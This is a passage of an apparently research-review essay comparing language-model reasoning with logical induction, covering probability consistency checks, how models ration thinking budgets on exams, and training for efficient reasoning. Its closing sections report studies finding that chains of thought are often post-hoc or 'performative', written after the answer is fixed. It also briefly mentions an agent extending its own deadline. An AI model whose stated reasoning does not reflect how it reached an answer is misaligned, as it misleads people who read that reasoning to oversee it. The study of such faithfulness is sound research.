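The last check is the martingale property for a single piece of evidence. Suppose a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing. It also gives an 80% chance if a certain senator supports the bill, a 40% chance if not, and even odds that the senator will support it. Its estimate after learning the senator's decision will average 60%, so its estimate should already be 60%. Nearly half of o1-mini's answers failed this check, so some of its future changes of mind are predictable from its own statements.

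Some failures may come from chance variation between conversations. A model that answers 0.5 one time and 0.6 the next will fail the paraphrase check without making a logical mistake. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) examined this possibility in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over the last 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of the 14 ranges that one can build from four basic ones. They asked about each range in a separate conversation.

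In one case, the model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall in a stock's price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%. At prices equal to these probabilities, a trader can buy a third of a share in each of the first two claims and sell a third of a share in the combined claim. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of total stakes.

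The guaranteed profit across all the stocks averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for the most consistent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. Averaging five answers to each question before looking for arbitrage reduced the profit only slightly for GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of its answers were the same all five times. Most of its inconsistency was therefore systematic. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased the guaranteed profit. The increase was significant when a user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and a user's uninformed guess of "around 70%" was among the remarks that increased the profit most.

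More consistent models also tend to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profits and Brier scores, although the Brier scores covered a much narrower range, from 0.197 to 0.216. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 for the conditional check on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.36 on questions from news. More capable models are probably better at both consistency and forecasting, which would produce a correlation even if consistency did not improve accuracy. A system can also easily be consistent without knowing anything about the question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that has to choose between three labels and passes every check in the paper by always answering 1/3 for each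 label and 2/3 for its negation.

### Whether more computation removes the inconsistency

The direct test would be to ask one model the same related questions at several thinking budgets, and none of these experiments does that. Andrews and Sarkar ran their 15 models at default reasoning settings, and *Beyond Calibration* disabled thinking in its comparison model. The high failure rates of o1-mini show that training a model to reason before answering does not guarantee consistency, but they do not show whether o1-mini would have been even less consistent with less thinking.

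*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment by Tak and colleagues in which models that used additional reasoning tokens complied much better with the axioms of expected utility. Those axioms concern preferences between gambles, and a model could order its preferences consistently but still assign inconsistent probabilities to related events.

Paleka and colleagues tested one way of spending more computation. Their program asks GPT-4o-mini a question along with logically related ones, treats the answers as prices, finds the consistent prices that a trader would move them to, and returns the adjusted answer. It can repeat this using the adjusted answers. With more rounds, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

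This method does not guarantee consistency even on the checks it targets. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the original question, the program compares the first two answers and returns about 0.55. When asked the first paraphrase, it compares the second and third and returns about 0.65. The program's answers are still 0.1 apart, because it compared each question with a different paraphrase.

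Andrews and Sarkar had more success by putting all 14 ranges in one prompt. This reduced GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit almost to zero, leaving roughly what rounding would produce. Like the stronger models in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the model can evidently make its probabilities consistent when the related claims are in the same prompt. Asking about a range together with its complement also lowered the profit, but asking about two ranges with a looser logical connection raised it.

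These results suggest that longer thinking will make a model more consistent only if the model uses the extra tokens to consider related claims. If a long chain of thought stays on one question and keeps adding reasons for one answer, the model has nothing to compare its credence with. In a logical inductor, traders that bet on several claims at once make these comparisons every day.

Training can make a model's probabilities somewhat more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to forecast events, then tested it with Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. Although the training did not target consistency, the average guaranteed profit fell by 15%. It fell by 75% on the check for claims joined by "and" and by 67% on the consequence check, but the model became less consistent between a claim and its negation.

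## Whether models spend thinking where it is worth most

Someone sitting an exam can reason well about every question they attempt and still get a poor mark if they spend half their time on a hard question worth two points. Logical induction provides no standard for judging this mistake, since a logical inductor doesn't choose what to think about. The usual standard comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 treated each computation as an action whose benefit has to be weighed against the time it takes.

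### The value of another step

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from a further step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) − maxₐ E(U(a) | b)] − cost(c).

Here c is the computation, b is what the reasoner believes now, b′ is what it will believe afterwards, and U(a) is the utility of an action a. Each maximum is the expected utility of the best action under the corresponding beliefs. The formula averages over the possible values of b′ because the reasoner doesn't know b′ in advance. A rational reasoner runs the computation with the highest value, and it stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

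Suppose an exam marks only the answers, and a model has a credence of 0.6 in the first of two possible answers to a 10-point question. Its expected score is 6 points if it answers now. Suppose another 1,000 tokens would move the credence to 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. The model would then choose an answer with a 90% or a 70% chance of being right, for an average of 8 points, so the tokens would add 2 points, to be weighed against the compute they use. If the tokens would move the credence only to 0.7 or 0.5, the expected Brier score would still improve by 0.01, but the extra thinking would add no points because neither result would give the model a reason to switch answers.

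When several questions compete for the same tokens, the tokens should go where they raise the expected score most, which may not be the question with the most points. If the next 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of solving a 10-point question from 50% to 60%, they would add 10 × 0.1 = 1 expected point. If they would raise the chance of solving a 4-point question from 20% to 70%, they would add 4 × 0.5 = 2 expected points, so the 4-point question should get them. If using 1,000 tokens also deducts 1.5 points from the score, the 10-point question should get no more thinking, because the deduction is larger than the expected gain.

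A system that values thinking in this sense should think longer about a question when the stakes rise, if more thinking can still help. It should spend more effort on questions where the expected gain is large, and less when tokens become more expensive. Most tests of language models can't measure this, because every question is worth the same and thinking longer carries no penalty.

### Exams with one budget

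An exam with a single reasoning budget can test whether a model spends thinking where it is worth most, because tokens used on one question are unavailable for the others. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used exams of 5, 10 and 20 mathematics problems. The prompt listed all the problems with their points, set one reasoning budget for the whole exam, and included an instruction to maximise the total score. The model could work in any order, skip problems and return to them. Software cut off the chain of thought when it reached the budget, and the model then gave its answers in a follow-up that didn't count towards the limit.

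The researchers made 50 exams of each length and presented the same problems in random order, easiest first, or hardest first. In one scoring scheme, every problem was worth 10 points. In the three other schemes, problems were worth 1 to 15 points, assigned at random, with more for harder problems, or with more for easier ones. The seven models were two small ones distilled from DeepSeek R1, three Qwen3 models, and previews of DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro. To measure effort, the researchers attributed the text after each question label in the chains (Q1, Q2 and so on) to that question.

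The table gives rank correlations averaged over the seven models. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work and order in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Effort and place in the prompt | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
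| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly started at the top of the list and worked down, and in longer exams they put less and less effort into the later questions. The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect. A model that began with the most valuable questions would have a strongly negative correlation in the last row.

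A model can safely ignore how many points each question is worth if its budget covers every question. In the five-question exams, the five open models seriously attempted four questions on average, so they had little need to ration their budget. In the 20-question exams, they seriously attempted only about eight, and V4-Flash fewer than five, so the points should have mattered a great deal.

Fan and colleagues think the shrinking effect of difficulty shows a reactive process, in which a model keeps going once it has started a hard problem but doesn't plan in advance to spend more effort on it. They may be right, but the correlation alone can't establish this, because planning could also weaken the link between difficulty and effort. A sensible student who is short of time, for example, skips the hardest questions.

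The choice of questions is better evidence. The researchers gave each model every problem separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and divided the problem's points by the tokens the model used. A 12-point problem that takes 6,000 tokens earns 2 points per thousand, while a 4-point problem that takes 1,000 earns 4, so a model short of tokens should start with the second. Problems the model failed got a value of zero. In 10-question exams with random points and the easiest problems first, the questions models worked on overlapped by 59% with an equally large set of the best-value questions, the same as expected by chance. They overlapped by 76% with the questions at the top of the list. About a third of all tokens went to problems the model had failed when given them separately. One attempt gives only a rough idea of how many tokens a problem needs, so even a good strategy would not score 100%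 on this measure, but it should beat chance.

When the easiest problems came first and also earned the most points, working down the list was close to the best strategy. When the hardest problems came first and the points stayed the same, V4-Flash and V4-Pro still mostly worked down the list, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points.

When the prompt listed the hardest problems first, all five open models followed the list least closely if the easier problems further down were worth the most. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between its order of work and the order in the prompt was 0.55 when harder problems earned more points, 0.26 when all problems earned the same, and −0.25 when easier problems earned more. The problems and their order were the same in all three cases, so the points evidently had some influence on where this model started.

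When told to plan how they would spend the budget, the open models seriously attempted 54% of the questions in 20-question exams, up from 40%. But they followed the order of the list almost as closely as before, and the correlation between their effort on a question and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The instruction led them to spread their effort more evenly, including over questions that were not worth it.

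A simple alternative is to divide the budget equally and ask each question separately. With five questions, models scored 2.6 points higher on average in the shared exam than with this equal split. With 20 questions, every model did worse in the shared exam, by 5 points on average. Part of this difference may come from the distraction of 20 problems in one prompt. In a smaller experiment with Python programs, four models followed the prompt's order almost perfectly (0.99), and their effort was again unrelated to the points (0.02).

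### Plans made in advance

In these exams, a model might have had a good plan and lost track of it. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested planning separately. They had each model attempt every problem once and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. Then they gave the model about 30 of these problems and a budget of half the tokens it had used on them. The model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, and allot tokens to each.

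The researchers scored each plan against the recorded results, on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches the best possible choice. When they assumed each problem would use as much compute as it had the first time, the plans averaged 0.10 across 30 combinations of model and reasoning mode. When they counted a problem only if the model had allocated at least that much compute to it, the average fell to −0.60.

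The binding rule is harsher than the rule for the random order, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a plan was worse than chance. A fairer comparison keeps the binding rule and the chosen problems and changes only the allocations. Giving each chosen problem an equal share closed 57% of the gap between the two averages, so the models would have done better without their estimates of how much thinking each problem would need.

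In *TRIAGE*, extended reasoning usually made models more accurate but did not reliably improve their plans. It did help them notice questions with no answer, on which any thinking is wasted. Across ten models, the share of these questions that models left out of their plans rose from 26% to 47%. Every problem was worth one point, because giving harder problems more points would have revealed which ones were hard. The test therefore doesn't measure whether models plan differently when some problems are worth more than others.

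### Adapting to difficulty

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle is like a panel of switches and a lamp. Two of the switches control the lamp by a known rule, such as "both must be on". The model sees the position of every switch and whether the lamp was on in several trials, and has to find the two that matter. The puzzles had 3 to 16 switches, which gives 3 to 120 possible pairs.

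One way to solve such a puzzle is to check one pair of switches at a time against every trial. Another is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one rules out. How well elimination works depends on the rule. Suppose there are ten switches, which make 45 pairs, and the lamp is lit with five switches on. That trial leaves only 10 pairs if both of the right switches must be on, but 25 if exactly one of them must be.

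The researchers tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and a thinking version of Qwen3, and their non-reasoning counterparts. The models mostly checked one pair at a time when there were few switches, and shifted towards elimination as the number of switches grew. They used elimination less for rules where it removes few pairs, and the Qwen models hardly used it for those rules. With more switches and more trials, R1's chains of thought grew longer and its accuracy stayed almost perfect. Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample.

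Hu and colleagues regard this as evidence that models weigh the benefit of more thinking against the computation it uses, even without being trained to save computation. The growth in length is weak evidence for that, because a fixed procedure would also produce longer chains on larger puzzles. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two three-digit numbers, whether or not anybody needs the answer. Hu and colleagues also mention another possible cause, that long chains compensate for limits in how well a model keeps track of intermediate results.

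The choice of strategy is more interesting, because the value of computation applies to how one thinks as well as to how long, as Oh and Gobet (2025) discuss in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*. These models used elimination where it saved the most work, as someone weighing the effort of each method would. But a model could also learn which method suits which puzzle because the right method more often leads to a right answer. The puzzles never varied in what a right answer was worth, and the models faced no penalty for using more tokens. The exams of Fan and colleagues separate difficulty from points, and there the same kind of model adapted to difficulty but mostly not to points.

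Difficulty can be a misleading guide to the value of extra thinking, since that thinking is wasted on a problem that is too hard. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) found that five reasoning models tended to write longer chains of thought for the visual puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30).

On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The result for people suggests that they gave up early on some puzzles. The pattern was similar on intuitive reasoning questions but less clear on a third task. When Wang analysed people and models separately on that task, longer attempts were more successful in both groups.

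Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the results compare different models on the same puzzle and don't show whether a given model would have done better to stop. Persistence can also be the right policy when continuing has no downside. A person who gives up on a puzzle can spend the time on something else, but a model trained only to get right answers has no such alternative. If extra tokens carry no penalty, even a 1% chance of success justifies using any number of them.

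### Foreseeing the gain and stopping in time

To stop at the right moment, a model must roughly estimate how much more thinking will help, which varies a great deal. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for each additional 500 tokens early in the chain of thought, but fell with additional tokens beyond 12,000. Accuracy on easy mathematics problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while hard ones benefited from up to about 8,000. Because a program enforced these lengths, the results show when models should stop without testing whether they would do so on their own.

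Models contain some of the information they need to decide how long to think. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could predict from the first few tokens of reasoning whether the final answer would be right. But to estimate the gain from thinking longer, a model needs to compare its chances of being right with and without the extra tokens. The gain is close to zero if the model will probably be right, or will probably be wrong, however long it thinks.

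Models' own forecasts are often poor. For example, the larger CALIBER model had uniformly high confidence before thinking. *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents to estimate how much budget a task would take, and their estimates were systematically too optimistic and changed between the first turn and later ones.

Several studies report that models think for too long. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cut chains of thought short at successive points and found that models could usually have given the right answer long before they stopped. This finding overstates the waste, because the researchers knew the right answer and the model did not. If the model's credence in its answer was only 0.6 at that point, another check might have been well worth the tokens.

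*Settle* (2026) takes an answer that has stopped changing as a better sign of wasted thinking. During training, the researchers cut each completed chain at several points and ask the model for a short answer at each. They then train the model to stop reasoning once the answer is stable, and not before. A stable answer can still be wrong, but thinking that won't change it won't correct it either. After training, the model has to recognise when its answer is stable without seeing the rest of the chain.

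In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at medium effort used only 7% to 20% of their thinking budget on multiple-choice questions. On longer tasks, some agents run out of budget and others stop too early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a budget of 5 million tokens. Many ran out, and some of these produced much better results when the researchers removed the limit. Another agent stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, after answering 49 cases in a job that contained millions. It had concluded that there were only 49, so it misjudged the size of the task rather than the value of more work.

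### Training models to weigh gain against cost

Developers can build the value of computation into training. De Sabbata and colleagues gave each chain of thought a reward of

log P(right answer with the chain) − log P(right answer without it) − γ × length,

where the probabilities are the model's own and γ is the price of a token. Suppose a 200-token chain costs 0.2 in total. If it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the first two terms come to log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the chain is worth its cost. If it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, they come to about 0.10 and the chain is not worth writing.

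The researchers sampled four chains for each question, kept those with a reward above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any chain that reaches a right answer. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights, their method scored 63.5% and STaR scored 61.9%, a difference within the margin of error, but their method used about a third fewer tokens per question (146 against 215). Its chain lengths also differed more between easy and hard questions than STaR's did, with chains up to 50% shorter on the easy ones.

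In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to ration a token budget. Each test had three mathematics problems in a fixed order. Before each problem, the model had to either skip it or predict whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. The training reward counted a correct answer only if the model had also predicted its length correctly.

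The clearest result comes from test papers with a 512-token limit and the harder problems near the start. The original model solved 0.15 problems per paper, 73% fewer than when the same problems were ordered from easy to hard. After training, it solved 0.93, only 14% below its easy-first score. The model had apparently learned to avoid using up its tokens on hard early problems, which V4-Flash and V4-Pro failed to do in Fan and colleagues' exams. Predicting how many tokens a problem would take helped mainly when tokens were scarce. With a 1,024-token limit, a version trained without the predictions did slightly better.

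These methods reward models for using fewer tokens but give every question the same value. A model could therefore learn which questions benefit from more thought without learning anything about their stakes. De Sabbata and colleagues' method also calculates the value of thinking during training, when the correct answers are available. Afterwards, the model follows what it has learned, and the method includes nothing that would make it write less if the user's price per token doubled.

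Dahal and colleagues' agent makes the calculation more explicit. The stage that proposes next steps isn't given the remaining budget, so it doesn't rule out steps that would use a lot of it before the controller weighs the options. For a proof with one doubtful lemma, the options might be to check the lemma, try another argument, or start again. The controller weighs them in words, without computing a numerical value for each.

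With the largest budgets, this agent outscored the direct controller in all 12 combinations of model and test, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per test. The two systems differ in several ways, including how the controller stores its history, so the gains can't be attributed solely to weighing options. On ProgramBench, the agent used 89% to 101% of its budget (work already under way could run slightly over). That is sensible if unused calls have no value, but it isn't evidence that the agent would save calls if using them were penalized.

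### Settings, habits and choices

A long chain of thought can have several explanations, which lead to different predictions. The user may have chosen a high effort setting, or training may have left the model with a habit of thinking longer about certain kinds of questions. The model may be choosing its effort by weighing the likely gain against the extra compute. Or it may prefer to think longer, regardless of the effect on the answer.

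| Explanation | If the points or the price of tokens change | If thinking can no longer change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| User's setting | Effort stays the same until the user changes the setting | The model may continue |
| Trained habit | Effort changes only in ways that training has taught | The model stops only if it has learned to recognise such cases |
| Calculated choice | Effort changes at once, even on unfamiliar tasks | The model stops |
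| Preference for thinking itself | Effort changes less than the gain would justify | The model continues, even at some cost |

Effort settings also have a large influence on how much commercial models think. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several settings and looked at the tasks each model solved at every setting, where higher effort could not improve the result. Raising the setting from low to extra high still increased GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on a set of software tasks from $0.27 to $1.24. They conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than an upper limit that the model adjusts to each task. Some extra checking may be reasonable, because a user who asks for high effort may care more about avoiding mistakes, and nobody knows beforehand which tasks are easy.

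The lowest reasoning setting can cost more than a higher one. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much. It wrote less before each action but needed many more actions.

Sun and colleagues also had models choose their own effort level from a task's description, which the models could not do reliably. Starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after a check showed that the answer was wrong worked better. For every model and test, this rule matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting. The rule uses a checker and allows several attempts, advantages that a model choosing in advance lacks, and it does not rely on the model to choose the effort level.

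The same is true of the system in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), which comes closest to a calculated choice. A separate controller reads the model's internal numbers and decides at each possible stopping point whether to continue. The utility of stopping there is

y − λC,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the number of tokens used, and λ is the price of a token. At a price of 0.00005, another 2,000 tokens cost 0.1, so they are worth buying only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. The controller first learns to predict outcomes without reference to the price, and then learns when to stop at a given price. A new price therefore requires a new stopping rule but leaves the predictions as they were. This separates what the system believes about the effect of thinking from how much it will pay for it, as the formula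 of Russell and Wefald does.

Whether a model itself responds to stakes is harder to test, because it isn't clear what counts as a stake for a language model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the models' own preferences as the stakes. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving the lives of different animals, and found consistent rankings. They then framed writing tasks as competitions in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

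Judges compared entries written for an outcome the model had ranked highly with entries written for one it had ranked low. They preferred the entries for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. So the models could write better entries and the judges could recognise them, but offering a preferred outcome did not improve the writing. The experiment did not measure how much the models thought, so they may have thought longer for a preferred outcome without writing better entries.

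A more direct test would deduct points for thinking and let the model choose how much to do. For example, a question could be worth 10 points, with one point deducted for each further 1,000 tokens. The tester would ask the same questions with different points and deductions, and include some on which thinking can't help, such as the result of an unseen coin toss. A model that weighs the benefit of thinking against the deduction should use more tokens when the question's points double, fewer when the deduction doubles, and none for the coin toss. None of the experiments above gives a model this choice.

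If a model did give something up to think about the coin, it might prefer thinking for its own sake, or it might habitually use whatever the prompt offers. The tester could distinguish these explanations by offering something equally useless, such as a block of random text, for the same sacrifice. An agent's attempt to extend its own deadline would be weaker evidence of a preference for thinking, because extra time helps with almost any goal.

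## Where the comparison with logical induction fails

Giving a language model a larger thinking budget differs in several ways from giving a logical inductor more days, though the comparison so far has treated the two as equivalent. Some of these differences change what the measurements mean.

### Days that add up

A logical inductor retains what it learns from one day to the next, because traders whose rules made money on settled claims have more to bet on new ones. A language model usually retains nothing from its chain of thought once the question is answered. Its reasoning on one problem may show that a certain shortcut fails, but the next conversation starts with the same weights and no record of that result. The model also rarely receives feedback on which of its answers were right, which an inductor needs to stay calibrated.

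Training may correspond better to the passing of days, because in reinforcement learning the updated weights carry what the model learned from settled answers over to new questions. One round of training would then correspond to one day, and a chain of thought to the computation an inductor does within a day to set its prices. But the theorems cover only finished prices, not what would happen if the inductor stopped halfway through the calculation, roughly as a model does when its thinking budget is small.

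Each new day gives a logical inductor both more experience and more computing time, while a larger thinking budget gives a language model only more computing time. This is a serious objection to treating tokens as days, though it doesn't make thinking budgets irrelevant. A developer can vary experience and computing time separately by saving copies of a model during training and running each copy at several budgets. The closest match to a later day is a later copy with a larger budget. Most experiments on thinking vary only the budget, so the expectation that accuracy should rise with it is based on an analogy with the theorems about logical induction and doesn't follow from them.

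Some systems also keep learning while in use. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) defines test-time memory as a state S that changes with each token x while the trained weights θ stay fixed:

Sₜ = U_θ(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Training fixes the update rule U, and the text determines what the model stores. *TIMA* (2026) describes an agent memory that keeps adapting to records of the agent's runs.

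Lessons can accumulate this way, but they may be false. Tent, an early method for learning at test time, adjusts a model to lower the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is highest when all answers look equally likely, so Tent makes the model more confident without checking whether its answers are right. A trader that pushed prices towards 0 or 1 without regard to the truth would lose money on every claim it pushed the wrong way.

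*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) suggests a way to test for more useful learning. It gives a model a record of earlier attempts at a task, including the rewards and the model's own reflections, and compares performance with and without the record. A tester could do the same with credences. The model would give credences in claims about a slow program's output, see which claims were true, and then give credences in new claims that it had no time to check by calculation. If its credences improved, the model would be doing on a small scale what provability induction describes, without any change in its weights.

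### Text that may be wrong

A logical inductor's deductive process supplies it with only proven statements, whereas a model's chain of thought builds on the model's own earlier text, including its mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of those mistakes. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Without thinking before it answered, even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

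The researchers then inserted made-up histories into the conversation, choosing what share of the totals were wrong. At turn 100, models were less accurate than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less susceptible to the earlier errors, but models that could think before each answer were unaffected by them.

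Thinking therefore fixes one form of the problem, on a task where every step is easy to redo, but it may not fix others. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) cites several reports of "contextual inertia", in which models fail to revise earlier inferences despite later evidence against them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a similar finding that models did not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

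Proof checkers and code execution partly close the gap. An early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues gives a theorem prover as an example of a deductive process. A model that works with Lean, or runs a program to test a conjecture on a million cases, receives statements that are true regardless of what it wrote earlier.

One difference remains. A deductive process eventually lists every theorem, including those nobody asked about, whereas a checker examines only the proofs a model submits. If the model tries to prove a false claim and never tries to refute it, it will see nothing but failures, and a failed proof doesn't refute anything. How far the failures should lower its credence depends on how good it is at finding proofs. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.8 and fails 50 times. If each independent attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding on a true claim, its credence should fall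 to

0.8 × 0.95⁵⁰ / (0.8 × 0.95⁵⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 0.24.

If the chance was only 0.1% per attempt, the credence should barely change, to 0.79. So even with a perfect checker, a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of its own ability before it can learn much from failure.

### One question, many credences

A logical inductor assigns each claim one credence per day. A language model that answers the same question in several chains of thought may give credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. One could treat each credence as a belief or treat their average, 0.7, as the model's belief, and the choice can determine whether the model passes a test.

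Suppose half of a set of claims are true. Each chain reports 0.8 or 0.2 for a claim, leans the right way 80% of the time, and errs independently of the other chains. Single chains are then perfectly calibrated. But if the claim is true, the average over many chains will be close to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

and if it is false, the average will be close to 0.32. Claims with an average of 0.68 are almost always true, so the averaged credences are badly underconfident. They are also more accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.10 against 0.16 for single chains. Real chains share many of their mistakes, which makes both effects smaller.

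Whether the martingale property holds depends even more on how credence is defined. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a method that replaces one sentence in a chain with a different one, lets the model continue from there many times, and records how the final answers change. A few sentences, mostly about planning or managing uncertainty, have a large effect. The method suggests another way to define the model's credence partway through a chain, as the share of continuations that end in a given answer.

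With that definition, the martingale property holds automatically. Suppose 60% of continuations end in "yes", and the next sentence can take two equally likely forms. If 90% of continuations end in "yes" after one form, 30% must do so after the other, because the two figures have to average 60%. This is true however well or badly the model reasons. Credences measured in other ways can drift, as Kim and colleagues found when they tracked option probabilities while a model answered one question repeatedly. A Martingale Score of zero is therefore informative only if the method of measuring credences could have produced a different score.

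A tester can avoid the ambiguity by fixing a procedure in advance, such as "run 50 chains at this budget and average the stated probabilities". The model and procedure together then give one credence per claim, up to a small sampling error. Logical induction allows this because its criterion applies to credences however a system computes them. But the verdict then applies to the whole procedure, not to the single chain a user might read.

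### What a finite test can establish

Suppose someone sets all of a logical inductor's credences to 0 on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is still a logical inductor. Their theorem, closure under finite perturbations, covers any changes to the credences on any finite number of days.

To see why, suppose a trader could exploit the ruined version. A second trader with the ruined prices written into its program could place the same orders as the first. Against the original inductor, it would pay different prices only on day 23. It trades a finite number of shares that day, so its profit differs from the first trader's by a fixed amount. A fixed difference can't make an unlimited profit limited or a limited loss unlimited. The second trader would therefore exploit the original inductor, which is impossible.

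This is why no finite experiment can show whether a system is a logical inductor. A reasoner could give any credences for a million days, however absurd, and still meet the criterion if it adopted the credences of a logical inductor from the next day onwards. A reasoner with a flawless record over the same period would fail if it then gave every claim a credence of 0 for ever. A language model with fixed weights and a maximum length of text can't be given the full test, because it can receive only a finite number of different questions.

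The criterion is also too weak for practical use, because anyone who relied on the inductor on day 23 would have received useless advice. Finite tests are stricter. A tester can choose a trading rule, a limit on losses and a set of claims, then measure how much the rule earns. The arbitrage checks and the Martingale Score are roughly tests of this kind. If a simple rule makes money on a thousand claims, the credences have a flaw that matters to their users, even if it would eventually disappear.

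In such tests, the tester should choose the rule before seeing the results, because if a hundred worthless rules are each tested at the 5% level, about five will seem to work. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because the criterion covers every efficient rule, and a model that resists ten rules may lose to an eleventh.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

Experiments on thinking budgets assume that the extra text contributes to the answer. If the answer is already fixed before the model writes that text, and the text only justifies it, then the text is not deliberation in the relevant sense.

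In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on five small models that had not been trained in long reasoning. They trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before the chain of thought began. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five, on four kinds of two-choice question.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | AUROC of the probe before the chain |
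|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was hardest to predict where the chain of thought helped most. For the other four models, AUROC on logical deduction was between 0.69 and 0.78.

The researchers also pushed the internal numbers in the direction the probe had found. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. The chain of thought then changed to fit the new answer. In one case, the model supported its new answer with the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a reasoning model, however, these pushes rarely changed the answer.

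A model that can answer correctly without reasoning may still change its answer when given faulty reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with three dots, at most 20% of the correct answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a chain with a mistake in it, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms, even though the models didn't need the reasoning on that task.

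In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at successive points in each chain of thought. They used a probe, made the model answer at once, and asked another language model to read the text so far. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from near the beginning, long before the other model could tell the answer from the text. The researchers call such reasoning performative. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast between the two question sets was sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning was still partly performative on GPQA Diamond.

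Stopping once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Phrases expressing backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost only in chains where the probe also registered a large change, so they were not merely stylistic. But the researchers got inconsistent results when they checked whether the phrases and the changes occurred at the same moment.

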